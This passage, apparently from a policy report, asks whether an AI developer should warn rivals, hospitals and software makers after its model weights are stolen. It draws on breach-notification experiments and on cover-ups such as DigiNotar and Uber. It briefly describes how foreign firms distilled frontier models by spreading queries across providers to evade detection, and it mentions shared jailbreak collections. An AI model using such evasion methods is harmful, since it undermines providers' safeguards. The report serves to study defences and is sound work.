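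They propose charging each member of a sharing group for the losses other members actually suffer, minus the losses expected if everyone shared fully and spent the right amount on security. Each firm would then have the same interest in preventing a rival's breach as its own. This would be very hard to apply to model weights, because the group would have to put a price on a stolen model, and much of the harm would fall on outsiders such as hospitals. A simpler penalty would be to stop sending warnings to a member that had concealed a theft, though this would leave that member easier to rob.

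Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, are more optimistic. In their model, sharing security information makes customers trust both firms more, which makes it easier for both to charge higher prices. When one firm shares more, the other does too. The incentive to share is stronger for large firms and for firms whose products are close substitutes, which describes the leading AI developers fairly well.

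But this result depends on customers knowing about the cooperation. A confidential theft warning would not reassure them, so the victim would risk a leak with no benefit to offset it. A leak might make customers trust every developer less, and in Gal-Or and Ghose's model firms share nothing when the effect on demand is negative. Leaks are a risk even when the recipient is a trusted body. In January 2003 the security firm NGSS accused CERT, a US government-sponsored centre for reporting software flaws, of passing NGSS's reports to potential competitors, and stopped working with it.

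### What the Frontier Model Forum's agreement covers

The leading developers already have a channel for such warnings, the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that AI companies founded in 2023. Its six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to share three kinds of information. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes these as vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern".

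The published description defines threats to include unauthorized access to frontier models, though it does not mention model weights. It gives attackers' identities, their routes of attack and the technical traces they leave as examples. A warning about an intruder who had reached the weights would easily fit this definition. A message about what the stolen model can do might fit under capabilities of concern, which include help with cyberattacks and biological weapons.

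The agreement also restricts recipients to using a warning for safety and security, which includes detecting intruders, finding weaknesses in their own systems and preparing for incidents, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). A rival's sales team therefore could not use news of the theft to win over the victim's customers. It is unclear how the Forum would punish a breach because, as the forum comment *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* notes, the full agreement is not public.

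In February 2026, Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had used the channel to exchange security vulnerabilities, safety protocols and collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. It said these exchanges had also helped the Forum develop resources for handling prompts that could serve both legitimate and dangerous work. The update does not mention a warning about stolen weights. This is weak evidence about whether members would send one, because there may have been no theft to report and the Forum keeps the exchanges confidential.

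A jailbreak is also much easier to admit to than a theft. Outsiders find jailbreaks in every developer's models, and a developer can fix one after telling its rivals. A developer whose weights are stolen cannot get them back, and its warning to rivals may become evidence in a lawsuit. The Forum says that sharing declines quickly when companies fear penalties, liability or a competitive disadvantage.

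The Forum also advises governments not to let participation in an information-sharing group trigger a duty to report to the authorities, because members would then share less. Industry supports the Forum, so its members stand to benefit from this advice. The concern is still reasonable for minor incidents, but it is less convincing for weight theft, because the FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline would apply whether or not the developer told a rival. A message to other developers might later show that the sender had missed the deadline, but a developer that had already reported to the government would have less reason to avoid sending one.

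Another limitation is that SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, does not belong to the Forum, although the September advisory lists Grok among the models that Chinese companies distilled. The Forum plans to try voluntary sharing with other frontier developers. Until it does, a victim would have to contact SpaceXAI directly or ask a government agency to do so.

### What the distillation warnings show

Developers have been quite open about distillation. Early in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic accused China-based firms including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of large-scale distillation of their models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) described common methods in the hope of encouraging shared norms. On 6 April, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google announced that they were sharing their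 detection methods through the Forum, according to *Frontier Model Forum*, a web commentary that relays a Bloomberg report. In a memo later that month, the White House said the government would share what it knew with American developers and help them coordinate, according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*.

In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI told developers to compare suspicious activity across model providers, cloud platforms and the intermediaries that resell access. The Chinese companies had spread their requests across these services so that no single one would see the whole campaign.

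This makes it unusually easy for developers to cooperate against distillation. Several are victims at once and each holds part of the evidence, so a company that shares its records can quickly get something useful back. In terms of the payoff table, further attacks are almost certain, and *c* is small because a developer whose model has been distilled can blame foreign competitors without admitting that an intruder got into its network. Publicity may even help it persuade the government to act against those competitors.

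Sharing warnings about weight theft has few of these advantages. A theft may affect only one developer at a time, and the victim may already hold most of the evidence. A rival could return the favor only after a later theft, which might never happen. Investigators may also ask the victim to stay silent, as they do in the invented case. The distillation exchange shows that rivals can run a joint channel when all of them benefit, but it is weak evidence that a company would use the channel to report its own worst security failure. OpenAI reportedly took ten days to tell Hugging Face about its models' intrusion, which is another reason to doubt that developers would warn one another promptly.

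The exchange was not especially fast either. The agencies say the distillation campaigns had begun by late 2024, and Just Security reports that Microsoft's researchers noticed suspicious use of OpenAI's service that year. The three developers announced their exchange more than a year later. They may have shared information privately before then, but the intruder in the invented case needed only three weeks to copy the weights.

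Still, the exchange probably makes a theft warning more likely. Security staff at rival companies now have a reason to talk regularly, and they are more likely to trust someone they already know with bad news. A victim that benefits from the exchange would also risk being shut out if rivals learned that it had hidden a theft, so it has a reason to warn them even if it expects no second theft.

### What competition law allows

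US competition law generally allows competitors to warn each other about hackers. It mainly targets agreements that raise prices, restrict output or otherwise reduce competition, and sharing information about an intruder's tools does none of these. In a 2014 joint policy statement, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed exchanges of cyber threat information were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The 2015 sharing law provides more explicit protection while it remains in force.

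The risk grows when a warning includes commercial plans. In the invented case, the developer has not yet released the stolen model. Its rivals would like to know what the model can do, how large it is and when it will go on sale, but they do not need this information to search for the intruder. Joint decisions are riskier still. Each rival could decide for itself to postpone a release while it checked its network, but an agreement to postpone releases together might look like an attempt to restrict competition.

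This concern became more pressing on 18 September 2026, when chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The Associated Press reported that month that the subscribers allege the companies' leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

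The lawsuit concerns the pace of development, so it does not directly threaten security warnings, but it could make company lawyers more cautious because the subscribers may ask the court for messages between the developers. A theft warning that also discussed delaying a release could be awkward for the companies even if the warning was lawful.

The government could reassure developers' lawyers with an exemption from antitrust law or with guidance from regulators. Guidance seems better for theft warnings, because an exemption broad enough to cover all talks about safety might also protect agreements that harm customers. The guidance could state which facts about a theft developers may share.

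The Forum's director made a similar request in June, when he told a House subcommittee that companies needed clear guidance on what security information they could share under antitrust and export-control law, especially about distillation (Meserole 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommends that the Department of Justice, the FTC and other agencies help the industry counter distillation. Guidance should also cover stolen weights, which are the more urgent case.

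Antitrust law is probably not the main obstacle to developers warning one another. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing their defences against distillation without a special exemption. A developer whose weights have been stolen has more to fear from its customers, its shareholders and the courts.

A short warning would reduce most of these risks. On day 3, the victim could tell its rivals that an intruder was using maintenance accounts to send out encrypted data at night, and describe how the intruder got in. It need not mention the weights, the model's abilities or the server addresses that investigators are watching. Its rivals might suspect a theft, and the intruder might notice if several companies suddenly fixed the same vulnerability, but the warning would reveal much less. If the warning cost the victim $2 million instead of $10 million and saved the rival $30 million instead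 of $50 million, the threshold in the earlier formula would fall from one-half to one-seventh. The victim would then gain by sending the warning even if it put the chance of another theft at only 15%.

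## Whether warnings change what defenders do

Warning a hospital or a rival developer about stolen weights is worth the risk only if the recipient acts. The calculations so far assumed that a hospital network starts work on the day it hears and finishes 30 days later. The best evidence on whether recipients act this promptly comes from computer security, where researchers have run experiments in which they find organisations with a known flaw, warn some of them at random and count who fixes it. Warnings often help, but in most of these experiments the majority of recipients did nothing.

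### The Heartbleed experiment

In April 2014 the public learned of Heartbleed, a flaw in common encryption software that let outsiders read passwords and secret keys from a server's memory. *Best Practices for Notification Studies for Security and Privacy Issues* (Maass, Pridöhl and colleagues, 2021) points out that many operators failed to fix it even though everyone in the field was discussing it. Seventeen days after the announcement, university researchers scanned the internet and still found 588,686 vulnerable machines. They excluded devices that the owners probably could not repair. *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* (2025), a review of warning campaigns, reports that they then notified the operators of 212,805 machines through 4,648 email addresses.

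The researchers split the addresses at random. Half received an email on 28 April that listed their vulnerable machines and linked to a repair guide. The other half received theirs on 7 May. The table shows the share of contacts that had fixed at least one machine.

| Time since the first emails | Warned on 28 April | Not yet warned |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 20.6% | 10.8% |
| 8 days | 39.5% | 26.8% |

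After the second batch of emails, the late group caught up, and both groups levelled off at around 57%. Because the contacts emailed first were chosen at random, the emails almost certainly caused the gap of nearly 13 percentage points after eight days. The measure is generous, though, since a contact with hundreds of vulnerable machines counted as soon as it fixed one.

The emails probably helped by listing the machines that were still vulnerable, since operators seem to have known about Heartbleed already. All seventeen operators who answered a survey had heard of the bug and done something about it before the email arrived. They said that the remaining machines were mostly outside their control or that their own scans had missed them. A developer whose weights have been stolen has no comparable list of vulnerable machines to give a hospital.

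Operators were also much less likely to complete the harder part of the repair. Heartbleed could have exposed the secret keys behind a site's security certificate, so a careful operator would replace both. Only 10% of the sites known to have been vulnerable replaced their certificates, and 14% of those kept the old key, so anyone who had stolen it could still use it.

### Who sends the warning and how much it says

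*You've Got Vulnerability* (Li, Durumeric and colleagues, 2016) tested different senders and messages on three problems. Some operators had left industrial control systems open to anyone on the internet. Others had firewalls that blocked traffic under the old internet address system but let it through under the new one, IPv6. A third group ran machines that attackers were using to amplify floods of junk traffic. The researchers emailed some operators directly, with either a short or a detailed message. For others, they asked either the cyber response team in the operator's country or the American team, US-CERT, to pass on the warning.

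The table gives the number of contacts in each group and the share that had fixed something two days later.

| Who received the warning | Control systems: contacts | Fixed | IPv6 firewalls: contacts | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The operator, in a detailed email | 413 | 6.8% | 632 | 9.8% |
| The national response team | 174 | 1.7% | 650 | 3.1% |
| US-CERT, to pass on | 493 | 1.0% | 578 | 1.4% |

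After two weeks, operators who received the detailed email were three times as likely to have fixed a control system as a comparison group of 657 contacts who received no warning. They were 2.4 times as likely to have fixed a firewall, but that comparison is weaker because the researchers had to warn everyone and used behaviour before the emails as the baseline. No group's fix rate exceeded 18%. No message made a significant difference for the junk-traffic machines, perhaps because earlier campaigns had already reached every operator willing to act.

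The groups reported to US-CERT did no better than operators who heard nothing. Li and colleagues suspect that US-CERT never forwarded the information, and one national team that should have received it told them it had not. These were routine flaws, and officials would presumably treat a stolen frontier model as more urgent. Still, a developer that reports a theft only to a government agency has little reason to assume that hospitals will hear about it.

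Detailed emails were about 56% more effective than short ones after two days, but the gap narrowed and was not statistically significant once the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. By the fifth day, warned operators were fixing their firewalls no faster than unwarned ones. A month later the researchers sent a second email to half of the operators who had ignored the detailed message, and it had no effect.

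That last result is a problem for sending a bare notice first and the details later. If the first message gives a hospital nothing to do, its staff may have stopped paying attention by the time the useful message arrives. But Li and colleagues sent their reminder to people who had already ignored full instructions, so a message with new information might work better.

### Why so many recipients do nothing

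In *Tell Me You Fixed It*, Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019) blame the disappointing results on the difficulty of reaching the right person and giving that person a reason to act. In an experiment on web applications, only 5.8% of 35,832 reports reached anyone. About 40% of the reports that somebody read led to a fix, so most reports failed before a recipient could decide whether to act.

*Snail Mail Beats Email Any Day* (2021) found that signed letters on university paper worked better than emails when researchers contacted website operators. *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web* (Maass, Stöver and colleagues, 2021) attributes the failure of emails partly to mistrust. When Li and colleagues emailed operators in the operators' own languages, some took the message for a fraud because they expected an American university to write in English. A limited circle would avoid many of these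 problems, because its members exchange names and phone numbers in advance.

Recipients who trust a warning may still think acting on it is someone else's job. *Behind the Curtain* (Stivala, Mrowczynski and colleagues, 2025), an interview study of web hosting companies, found that they often leave flaws in customers' web applications alone because they consider those applications the customer's responsibility. Similarly, a hospital may wait for the manufacturer to update a scanner while the manufacturer waits for the hospital to book the work. A theft notice sent to both that specified what each should do would remove that excuse.

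Warnings work better when the remedy is easy. *Uncovering the Role of Support Infrastructure in Clickbait PDF Campaigns* (2024) examined PDFs that criminals had planted on other people's websites to lure visitors to scams. After a warning, 29.6% of the PDFs disappeared, compared with 6.1% in the control group. Website owners could simply delete the files, although finding out how the criminals had got in would take longer.

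### EternalBlue and the limits of a quiet fix

The closest historical parallel to a weight theft is probably the loss of EternalBlue, a tool the NSA used to break into Windows computers. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began leaking NSA tools in August 2016. According to The Hill, which cites former NSA employees interviewed by the Washington Post, the agency then warned Microsoft about the flaw EternalBlue relied on. Microsoft released a fix on 14 March 2017, and the group published the tool a month later. On 12 May attackers used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded a ransom.

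Telling Microsoft about the flaw led to a fix before the tool was public, but customers had to install it, and few knew why it was urgent. Microsoft thanked many people for reporting other flaws that month but named nobody for this one, according to Engadget's *Microsoft says it already patched 'Shadow Brokers' NSA leaks* (2017). The Department of Homeland Security ran what an official called an "aggressive awareness campaign", according to Fortune (2017), but a former Pentagon official told the Post that no top official had stressed how serious the flaw was.

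The National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, reports in *Investigation* (2017) that NHS Digital, which ran the health service's computer systems, sent critical alerts in March and April telling NHS organisations to install the fix. WannaCry still locked 34 of England's 236 hospital trusts out of their devices and disrupted another 46. The health service cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. Most of the infected machines ran Windows 7, for which the fix was available.

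The attack came 59 days after the fix, almost twice as long as the hospital network in the invented case needs. The auditors' account suggests why some trusts were not ready. The health department had no formal way to check whether trusts had followed an alert. NHS Digital had inspected security at 88 trusts, none of which passed, but it could not order any of them to improve.

The alerts may have helped, since most trusts escaped and some of them may have installed the fix because of an alert. But a researcher also found a way to stop WannaCry on the first evening, before it had reached everyone, and there is no group of unwarned trusts to compare against. The lack of instructions on the day itself clearly caused disruption. Some of the 46 disrupted trusts had shut down their email and other systems because central advice came too late.

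### FireEye's warning with a remedy attached

FireEye, an American security company, handled a theft of attack tools differently. On 8 December 2020 it announced that state-sponsored hackers had stolen the tools it used to test its customers' defences. FireEye (2020) said it did not know whether the hackers would use the tools or publish them. That day it also released hundreds of countermeasures, mostly patterns that common security products could use to recognise the tools, along with a list of the software flaws that defenders should fix first. CISA's *Theft of FireEye Red Team Tools* (2020) pointed defenders to this material.

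Security teams could load FireEye's detection patterns into their equipment the afternoon they were released, without deciding how worried to be. FireEye had also shared the patterns privately with partners and government agencies. This is about as good as a theft warning can be, but it is hard to say how much harm it prevented. The stolen tools exploited no flaws unknown to software makers, and many were already public or resembled public ones. FireEye had not seen anyone use the stolen copies. If they never turned up in an attack, the countermeasures may have deterred the thief, or the thief may never have needed the tools.

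A developer could copy only part of this. FireEye's patterns worked because each tool was a fixed program with recognisable features, but a stolen model can write new attack code every time. The list of flaws is easier to copy, because the developer in the invented case already has one from its own tests.

FireEye's more valuable warning came five days later, when it revealed the SolarWinds campaign. Customers could then disconnect the affected software, and CISA ordered federal agencies to do so. A rival AI developer may also benefit more from learning how the intruder got in than from learning what was taken.

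### Lists, deadlines and phone calls

CISA publishes a catalogue of software flaws that attackers are known to be using. Federal agencies must fix each one by a deadline, and anyone else can use the list to decide what to fix first. This helps because attackers use only a small fraction of known flaws, less than 4% according to CISA figures quoted by Bitsight (2024), a company that scans networks from the outside.

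Bitsight found that organisations fixed flaws listed in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue 3.5 times faster than other flaws, though half of the listed flaws took more than 174 days to fix, as The Record reported. Listing doesn't explain the whole difference, because CISA lists flaws that attackers are already using, and those flaws attract news coverage and vendors' warnings anyway. Dark Reading's *Does CISA's KEV Catalog Speed Up Remediation?* reports that the difference in speed was smaller among critical flaws, at 2.6 times, and almost vanished among medium-severity ones.

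Deadlines also seem to matter. Federal agencies were 63% more likely than other organisations to fix a flaw by the deadline, according to SC Media's *Accelerated patching found with CISA KEV catalog-listed flaws*. Only 40% of the organisations that were free to ignore the deadlines met them, and local governments and schools were among the slowest. Better-funded security teams may explain part of the difference. *To Patch or Not to Patch* (2025) found little data on what CISA's orders had changed.

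Nothing suggests that defenders have sped up since. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026*, a summary of an annual report on data breaches, reports that the median time to install a fix grew by 11 days in a year. In June 2026 CISA told federal agencies to fix the most dangerous flaws within three days, according to Tenable. Schappert (2026) argues in *Mythos access by Discord group reveals real danger of AI-powered hacking* that models like Claude Mythos have left defenders only hours to respond. If that is even roughly right, a warning that cuts the median from six months to two would still leave defenders too slow for many attacks.

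CISA also contacts organisations one at a time. In 2023 it sent 1,754 warnings about internet-facing devices with flaws that ransomware gangs exploit, and owners fixed, shielded or disconnected 852 of the devices, or 49%. Some owners would have acted without a warning, as 27% of the unwarned Heartbleed contacts did within eight days. That year, CISA staff also warned organisations more than 1,200 times that intruders were already inside their networks and seemed about to lock their files. A few of these organisations stopped the attack in time, but a count of warnings and some success stories are not enough to calculate a success rate. The developer of a stolen model could rarely give warnings as specific as CISA's.

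### What early access to a model achieved

The best evidence on giving defenders a powerful tool, rather than a warning, comes from Anthropic's Project Glasswing. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) studied 13 companies with early access to Claude Mythos Preview, including Apple, Google and Microsoft. Mosk compared them mainly with 267 Chinese firms, because Anthropic's rules barred those firms from using its models throughout the period.

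Mosk counted the software flaws that each firm's products had in public databases from October 2025 to September 2026, six months either side of the launch. The method, called difference-in-differences, asks whether the Glasswing firms' numbers grew faster than the Chinese firms' numbers after the launch. In simplified form the equation is:

log(1 + *N*) = *a* + *m* + *β* × *G*

*N* is the number of flaws disclosed in one firm's products in one month. *a* allows for lasting differences between firms, and *m* for anything that affected all firms in the same month. *G* is 1 once a firm has the model and 0 before that. Mosk's estimate of *β* is 0.784, which means the Glasswing firms' disclosures grew to about 2.2 (e^0.784) times what they would have been if those firms had followed the Chinese trend.

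| Outcome at the Glasswing firms | Result |
|---|---|
| Flaws disclosed, compared with Chinese firms | up about 120%, or 36 more per firm each month |
| Flaws disclosed, compared with 26 large non-Chinese firms, to May 2026 | up about 40% |
| High-impact flaws, compared with Chinese firms | up about 150% |
| Flaws found by the firm's own staff | from about 4 to 32 per firm each month |
| Time taken to fix reported flaws | no detectable slowdown |
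| Share of flaws exploited within a month, compared with Chinese firms | down 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4% |
| Number of flaws exploited, compared with large non-Chinese firms | no detectable change |

Several checks support the main result. Mosk found no effect when testing a false launch date one year earlier, and the increase remained when any one firm was left out. After Mosk allowed for a separate upward trend among the Glasswing firms since January 2024, disclosures still roughly doubled. Most of the newly disclosed flaws had been registered recently, so the firms were not simply clearing out old reports.

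The size of the effect is much less certain. The increase measured against large non-Chinese firms was only a third as big as the increase measured against Chinese firms. The non-Chinese firms are more like the Glasswing companies in how they publish flaws, but that comparison covers only the two months after the launch, when many of the flaws discovered had not yet been fixed. Anthropic did not name most of the organisations with access, and if any of them were in the comparison group, the 40% figure is too low. The comparison with Chinese firms covers a longer period, but China requires vendors to report flaws to a ministry, and its firms are generally smaller.

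The share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploited fell because the firms disclosed many flaws that attackers were not using, while the number of exploited flaws stayed about the same. Mosk calls the decline suggestive. The data rule out a doubling of attacks, but the numbers are too small to rule out a moderate change in either direction. Attacks in the first six months may also have relied on flaws that attackers had found before the launch.

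Mosk concludes that as flaws are found faster, fixing them may become the bottleneck. Anthropic said that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, whereas the extra disclosures at the 13 firms came to about 470 a month. The data also end when the software maker or a distributor releases a fix, so they do not show whether any hospital installed it, and WannaCry did its damage on computers where an available fix had not been installed.

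Independent researchers also responded. Those who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch and about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese firms. Part of the decline may have begun before the launch, but the shift suggests that helping a few large companies can free skilled people to protect others.

Project Glasswing gives a hint about how defenders would respond to a warning, although it was not one itself. Anthropic announced the model publicly, so the Chinese firms knew that software could now find flaws very quickly. They had good reason to search their code and had their own, weaker models to do it with, but their disclosures showed no comparable rise. If knowing about the danger were enough, the gap should have been smaller. However, a theft by a hostile state would be more alarming than a product launch and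 might persuade a company to assign more people to the search.

### Health alerts

In biosecurity, no experiment appears to have tested whether DNA-synthesis firms check orders more carefully, or laboratories test more samples, after a threat advisory. The closest research is on doctors and routine messages. In one American trial, health officials sent clinicians alerts by email, fax or text message, and interviewers later asked the clinicians what they remembered. Those who received more alerts each week were less likely to remember a particular one. Studies of official US drug-safety warnings have found that some changed prescribing quickly, but many had a delayed effect or none.

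A drug warning names the drug and usually the patients at risk. A notice that a stolen model "helps with pathogen work" gives a doctor much less specific information, and an email read three weeks earlier may not prompt doctors who have never seen a case of anthrax to consider it. Synthesis firms are more likely to act on a warning, because they are few and already screen their orders. A public health agency could test this cheaply by sending a mock advisory to half of the firms two weeks before the rest and comparing how many suspicious orders each half held for review during that time.

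### What a theft notice would need

The experiments suggest that warnings work best when they go straight to the person responsible, come from a sender that person recognises, and explain what to fix. Early delivery matters too, but it was not enough for the NHS, which received its first alerts two months before WannaCry. A notice of weight theft could easily come from a trusted sender, such as a hospital's existing software supplier or its ISAC. Making the notice specific is harder, and how specific it can be depends on who receives it.

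Notices to software makers and rival developers could be much like the successful ones, because they could describe a specific flaw in a product or an intruder's specific methods. Network operators could get a list of fixes to install by a certain date, if the software makers have released them. A hospital told only of the theft would be worse off than the Heartbleed contacts, most of whom had a list of machines and still took more than a week to fix one.

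The low response rates also change the earlier comparison between warning defenders on day 3 and waiting until day 63, which assumed that every warned hospital network would prepare. The table instead assumes that only some networks prepare because of the warning, and that preparing prevents half the harm to a network. It uses the 195-day window, a network that needs 30 days to prepare, and an attack that would do $1 billion of harm across all the networks. The last column shows how likely investigators would have to be to destroy every copy for silence to be the better choice.

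| Networks that prepare because of the warning | Harm avoided by telling them 60 days sooner | Chance of success that would justify silence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $154 million | 21% |
| 50% | $77 million | 9% |
| 13% | $20 million | 2% |

The 13% is the Heartbleed experiment's result after eight days, and a warning about a theft by a foreign state might well prompt a stronger response than an email from a university. But if hospitals responded no better than that, investigators with even a 2% chance of recovering the weights would have a reasonable argument for delay. People who want defenders told promptly therefore also need someone to phone the hospitals that have not replied and help those that cannot do the work. The health department in England was not set up to do this in 2017.

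Software makers are the exception, because a few dozen security teams can produce fixes for millions of customers. The Glasswing firms fixed reported flaws as quickly as before even as the number of disclosures rose sharply. If the developer can make only 20 calls on day 3, it should probably call companies like these and ask each one to tell its customers which update is urgent.

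## What followed when breaches were kept quiet

Many recipients ignore even a good warning, but sending none can still cause harm. Several companies have found a breach and kept it from the people it endangered, and some of those people suffered as a result. Because a breach can do damage before the company notices it, the silence accounts only for later harm that the people at risk could have prevented if they had known.

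None of the cases below was a confirmed theft of model weights. But in the first two, the thief took something mainly useful for attacking other people, and stolen weights with hazardous capabilities are dangerous because they can be used the same way.

### DigiNotar's 41 days

A browser verifies that a site is really google.com by checking its certificate, a kind of digital identity card. Companies called certificate authorities issue the certificates, and browsers accept any certificate from an authority on their list. DigiNotar was a small Dutch authority that also issued certificates for the Dutch government. Someone who could both forge a DigiNotar certificate for Google and divert people's internet traffic could read their email without most browsers showing a warning.

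In 2011 an intruder broke into the certificate authority DigiNotar and forged hundreds of certificates. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the final report of the security firm Fox-IT, dates the break-in to 17 June and the first forged certificate to 10 July. DigiNotar's staff discovered the forgeries on 19 July, after they repaired a routine check. They revoked 128 certificates at once and another 204 by 27 July, according to Fox-IT's interim report, *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (Prins, 2011). On 28 July they saw that someone in Iran had been checking forged certificates. By the end of the month they thought they had contained the intrusion, and they did not make it public.

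DigiNotar had missed a certificate for Google that did not appear in its own records. Attackers used it to intercept people's traffic to Google from 4 August until DigiNotar revoked it on the evening of 29 August. Fox-IT counted about 300,000 affected internet addresses, nearly all in Iran. The attackers could read email as it passed and copy the cookies that kept people logged in, which would have given them access to those people's mailboxes. Nobody knows how many people the Iranian authorities arrested or questioned as a result.

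A Gmail user in Iran raised the alarm on 28 August, posting on a Google support forum that Chrome, which made extra checks on Google's own certificates, had refused to open Gmail. By 3 September the Dutch government had publicly withdrawn its trust in DigiNotar, and most browser makers had stopped accepting its certificates.

So the browser makers had needed about five days. If DigiNotar had told them on 19 July and they had worked at the same pace, the protection would have been ready on 24 July, 11 days before the mass interception began. Even a warning on 28 July, when the staff saw the activity from Iran, would have allowed them to finish two days before it began. People would still have had to update their browsers, and the attackers might have started earlier if they had learned that DigiNotar knew about the breach. Still, DigiNotar's silence probably made much of the interception possible.

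Poor investigation also accounts for some of it. On 1 September, on Fox-IT's advice, DigiNotar changed the server that browsers use to check whether a certificate has been revoked, so that it rejected any certificate missing from the company's records. DigiNotar could have done this in July without telling anyone. It thought it had found all the forgeries, but the intruder had controlled the servers that held most of the logs and had tampered with some of them. Hoogstraaten and colleagues point out that the absence of suspicious entries in such logs proves nothing. DigiNotar was therefore poorly placed to decide alone that outsiders had nothing to fear. As late as 30 August it insisted that its government certificates were safe, according to *Dutch government websites safety not guaranteed* (2011). Within days an outside review found that the intruder had reached the server that managed them.

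DigiNotar was bankrupt by 20 September, 22 days after the news broke. The experience of Comodo, a larger certificate authority, is some evidence that the cover-up was to blame. Comodo had suffered a similar attack in March 2011, and the DigiNotar intruder left a signature that had also turned up there. Comodo revoked the nine forged certificates and told the browser makers within days, before the news became public, and it survived. But Comodo also had a smaller problem, because it knew which certificates the attacker had obtained. DigiNotar could no longer vouch for any of its certificates, and that might have bankrupted it even if it had been honest about the breach.

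The DigiNotar breach also had an unusually good remedy, since a few browser makers could make the forged certificates useless almost everywhere, which nobody can do to a copied model. In the invented case, a warning on day 3 would start a long round of repairs in many organisations, so the same 41 days of silence would probably do less avoidable harm to each of them.

### RSA's half-warning

RSA, an American security company, made SecurID tokens, small devices that display a new login code every minute or so. Each token computes its codes from a secret number, known as a seed, and RSA kept copies of the seeds. Tens of millions of people used the tokens, many of them at banks, government agencies and arms makers. In March 2011 intruders broke into RSA's network and stole data about the tokens.

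RSA announced the breach on 17 March in a public letter that left out the most important fact, whether the intruders had the seeds. The letter said that the stolen information did not allow a direct attack on the tokens, but admitted that it could weaken them as part of a wider one. RSA argued that more detail would help the attackers, and it reportedly told some customers more under confidentiality agreements. In 2021, after their own ten-year confidentiality agreements had expired, former RSA employees told Wired that the intruders had copied seeds.

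On 21 May, 65 days after the letter, the arms maker Lockheed Martin detected an attack on its network. Lockheed said it had stopped the attack before losing any customer, programme or employee data. RSA confirmed on 6 June that the attackers had used data from the March theft, and it offered to replace customers' tokens.

RSA had therefore disclosed the theft but not what the thief could do with the stolen data. A customer who knew in March that the seeds had been stolen would have had good reason to demand new tokens or stop using the old ones for remote logins. RSA could not have replaced tens of millions of tokens in two months, but it might have replaced those of the largest arms makers. Even so, the vague notice was of some use. Raytheon, another arms maker, told reporters that steps it took in March, after RSA's first message, had protected its network. That is Raytheon's own account,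 but it fits the evidence that well-staffed organisations can act on a warning with few details.

RSA's parent company, EMC, spent $66 million on the aftermath in one quarter. Much of this spending would have been necessary whether RSA admitted the compromise in March or in June, since it had to replace the tokens either way.

The developer in the invented case might be tempted to make the same compromise by announcing "unauthorized access to research systems" without mentioning that the intruder may have a model that finds unknown software flaws. The announcement would be true, and it would alert the intruder as much as a full one would, but software makers would learn almost nothing from it about what to do next.

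### What silence saved Yahoo and Uber

Yahoo and Uber lost personal data rather than a tool for attacking others. Their cases are therefore more useful for understanding why companies hide breaches and what consequences the companies face if they are found out.

Yahoo's security staff learned in December 2014 that Russian hackers had copied its user database, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The company told the 500 million affected users in September 2016, while it was selling its main business to Verizon. American prosecutors later charged two officers of the Russian security service FSB and two hackers, alleging that the group had used the stolen data to get into the accounts of journalists, officials and company employees. Users could probably have shut the group out by changing their passwords, so Yahoo's delay in telling them seems to have let the spying continue.

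In December 2016, Yahoo also announced a second breach, from August 2013, and ten months later it admitted that the breach had affected all 3 billion of its accounts. Yahoo appears not to have known about this breach until late 2016, so it was not concealing it before then, and a law requiring prompt notice would not have shortened the three-year delay.

The Securities and Exchange Commission fined Yahoo's successor company $35 million in 2018. Verizon had already cut its offer for Yahoo by $350 million, or about 7%. Part of that cut reflected the breaches themselves, so disclosure in 2014 would also have cost Yahoo money.

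In the autumn of 2016, two hackers stole data on 57 million Uber riders and drivers. Uber's security chief, Joe Sullivan, learned of the breach in November, ten days after testifying to the Federal Trade Commission, which was investigating an earlier one. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 through a programme meant for researchers who report flaws, and had them sign agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. A new chief executive announced the breach a year later. By then, according to prosecutors, the same hackers had broken into another company, Lynda.com, and tried to extort money from it. A prompt report to the police might have prevented that. The riders and drivers, if warned, could have done little beyond watching for fraud.

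Uber paid $148 million to settle with the American states over its concealment of a 2016 data breach. In 2022, a jury convicted Joe Sullivan, its former security chief, of obstructing the Federal Trade Commission and concealing a felony. The court gave him three years' probation, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in March 2025.

Penalties like these deter a company only if it thinks it is likely enough to be found out. Suppose disclosure would cost it $50 million in lost business and legal bills (an invented figure), while a failed cover-up would cost the $148 million that Uber paid. Silence is then cheaper on average if the chance of exposure is below about 34%. Thefts of personal data tend to come to light because thieves sell the data or demand a ransom. A foreign intelligence service that has stolen model weights has no reason to reveal the theft, so a developer might reasonably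 put its chance of exposure well below a third.

### Two AI breaches that journalists revealed

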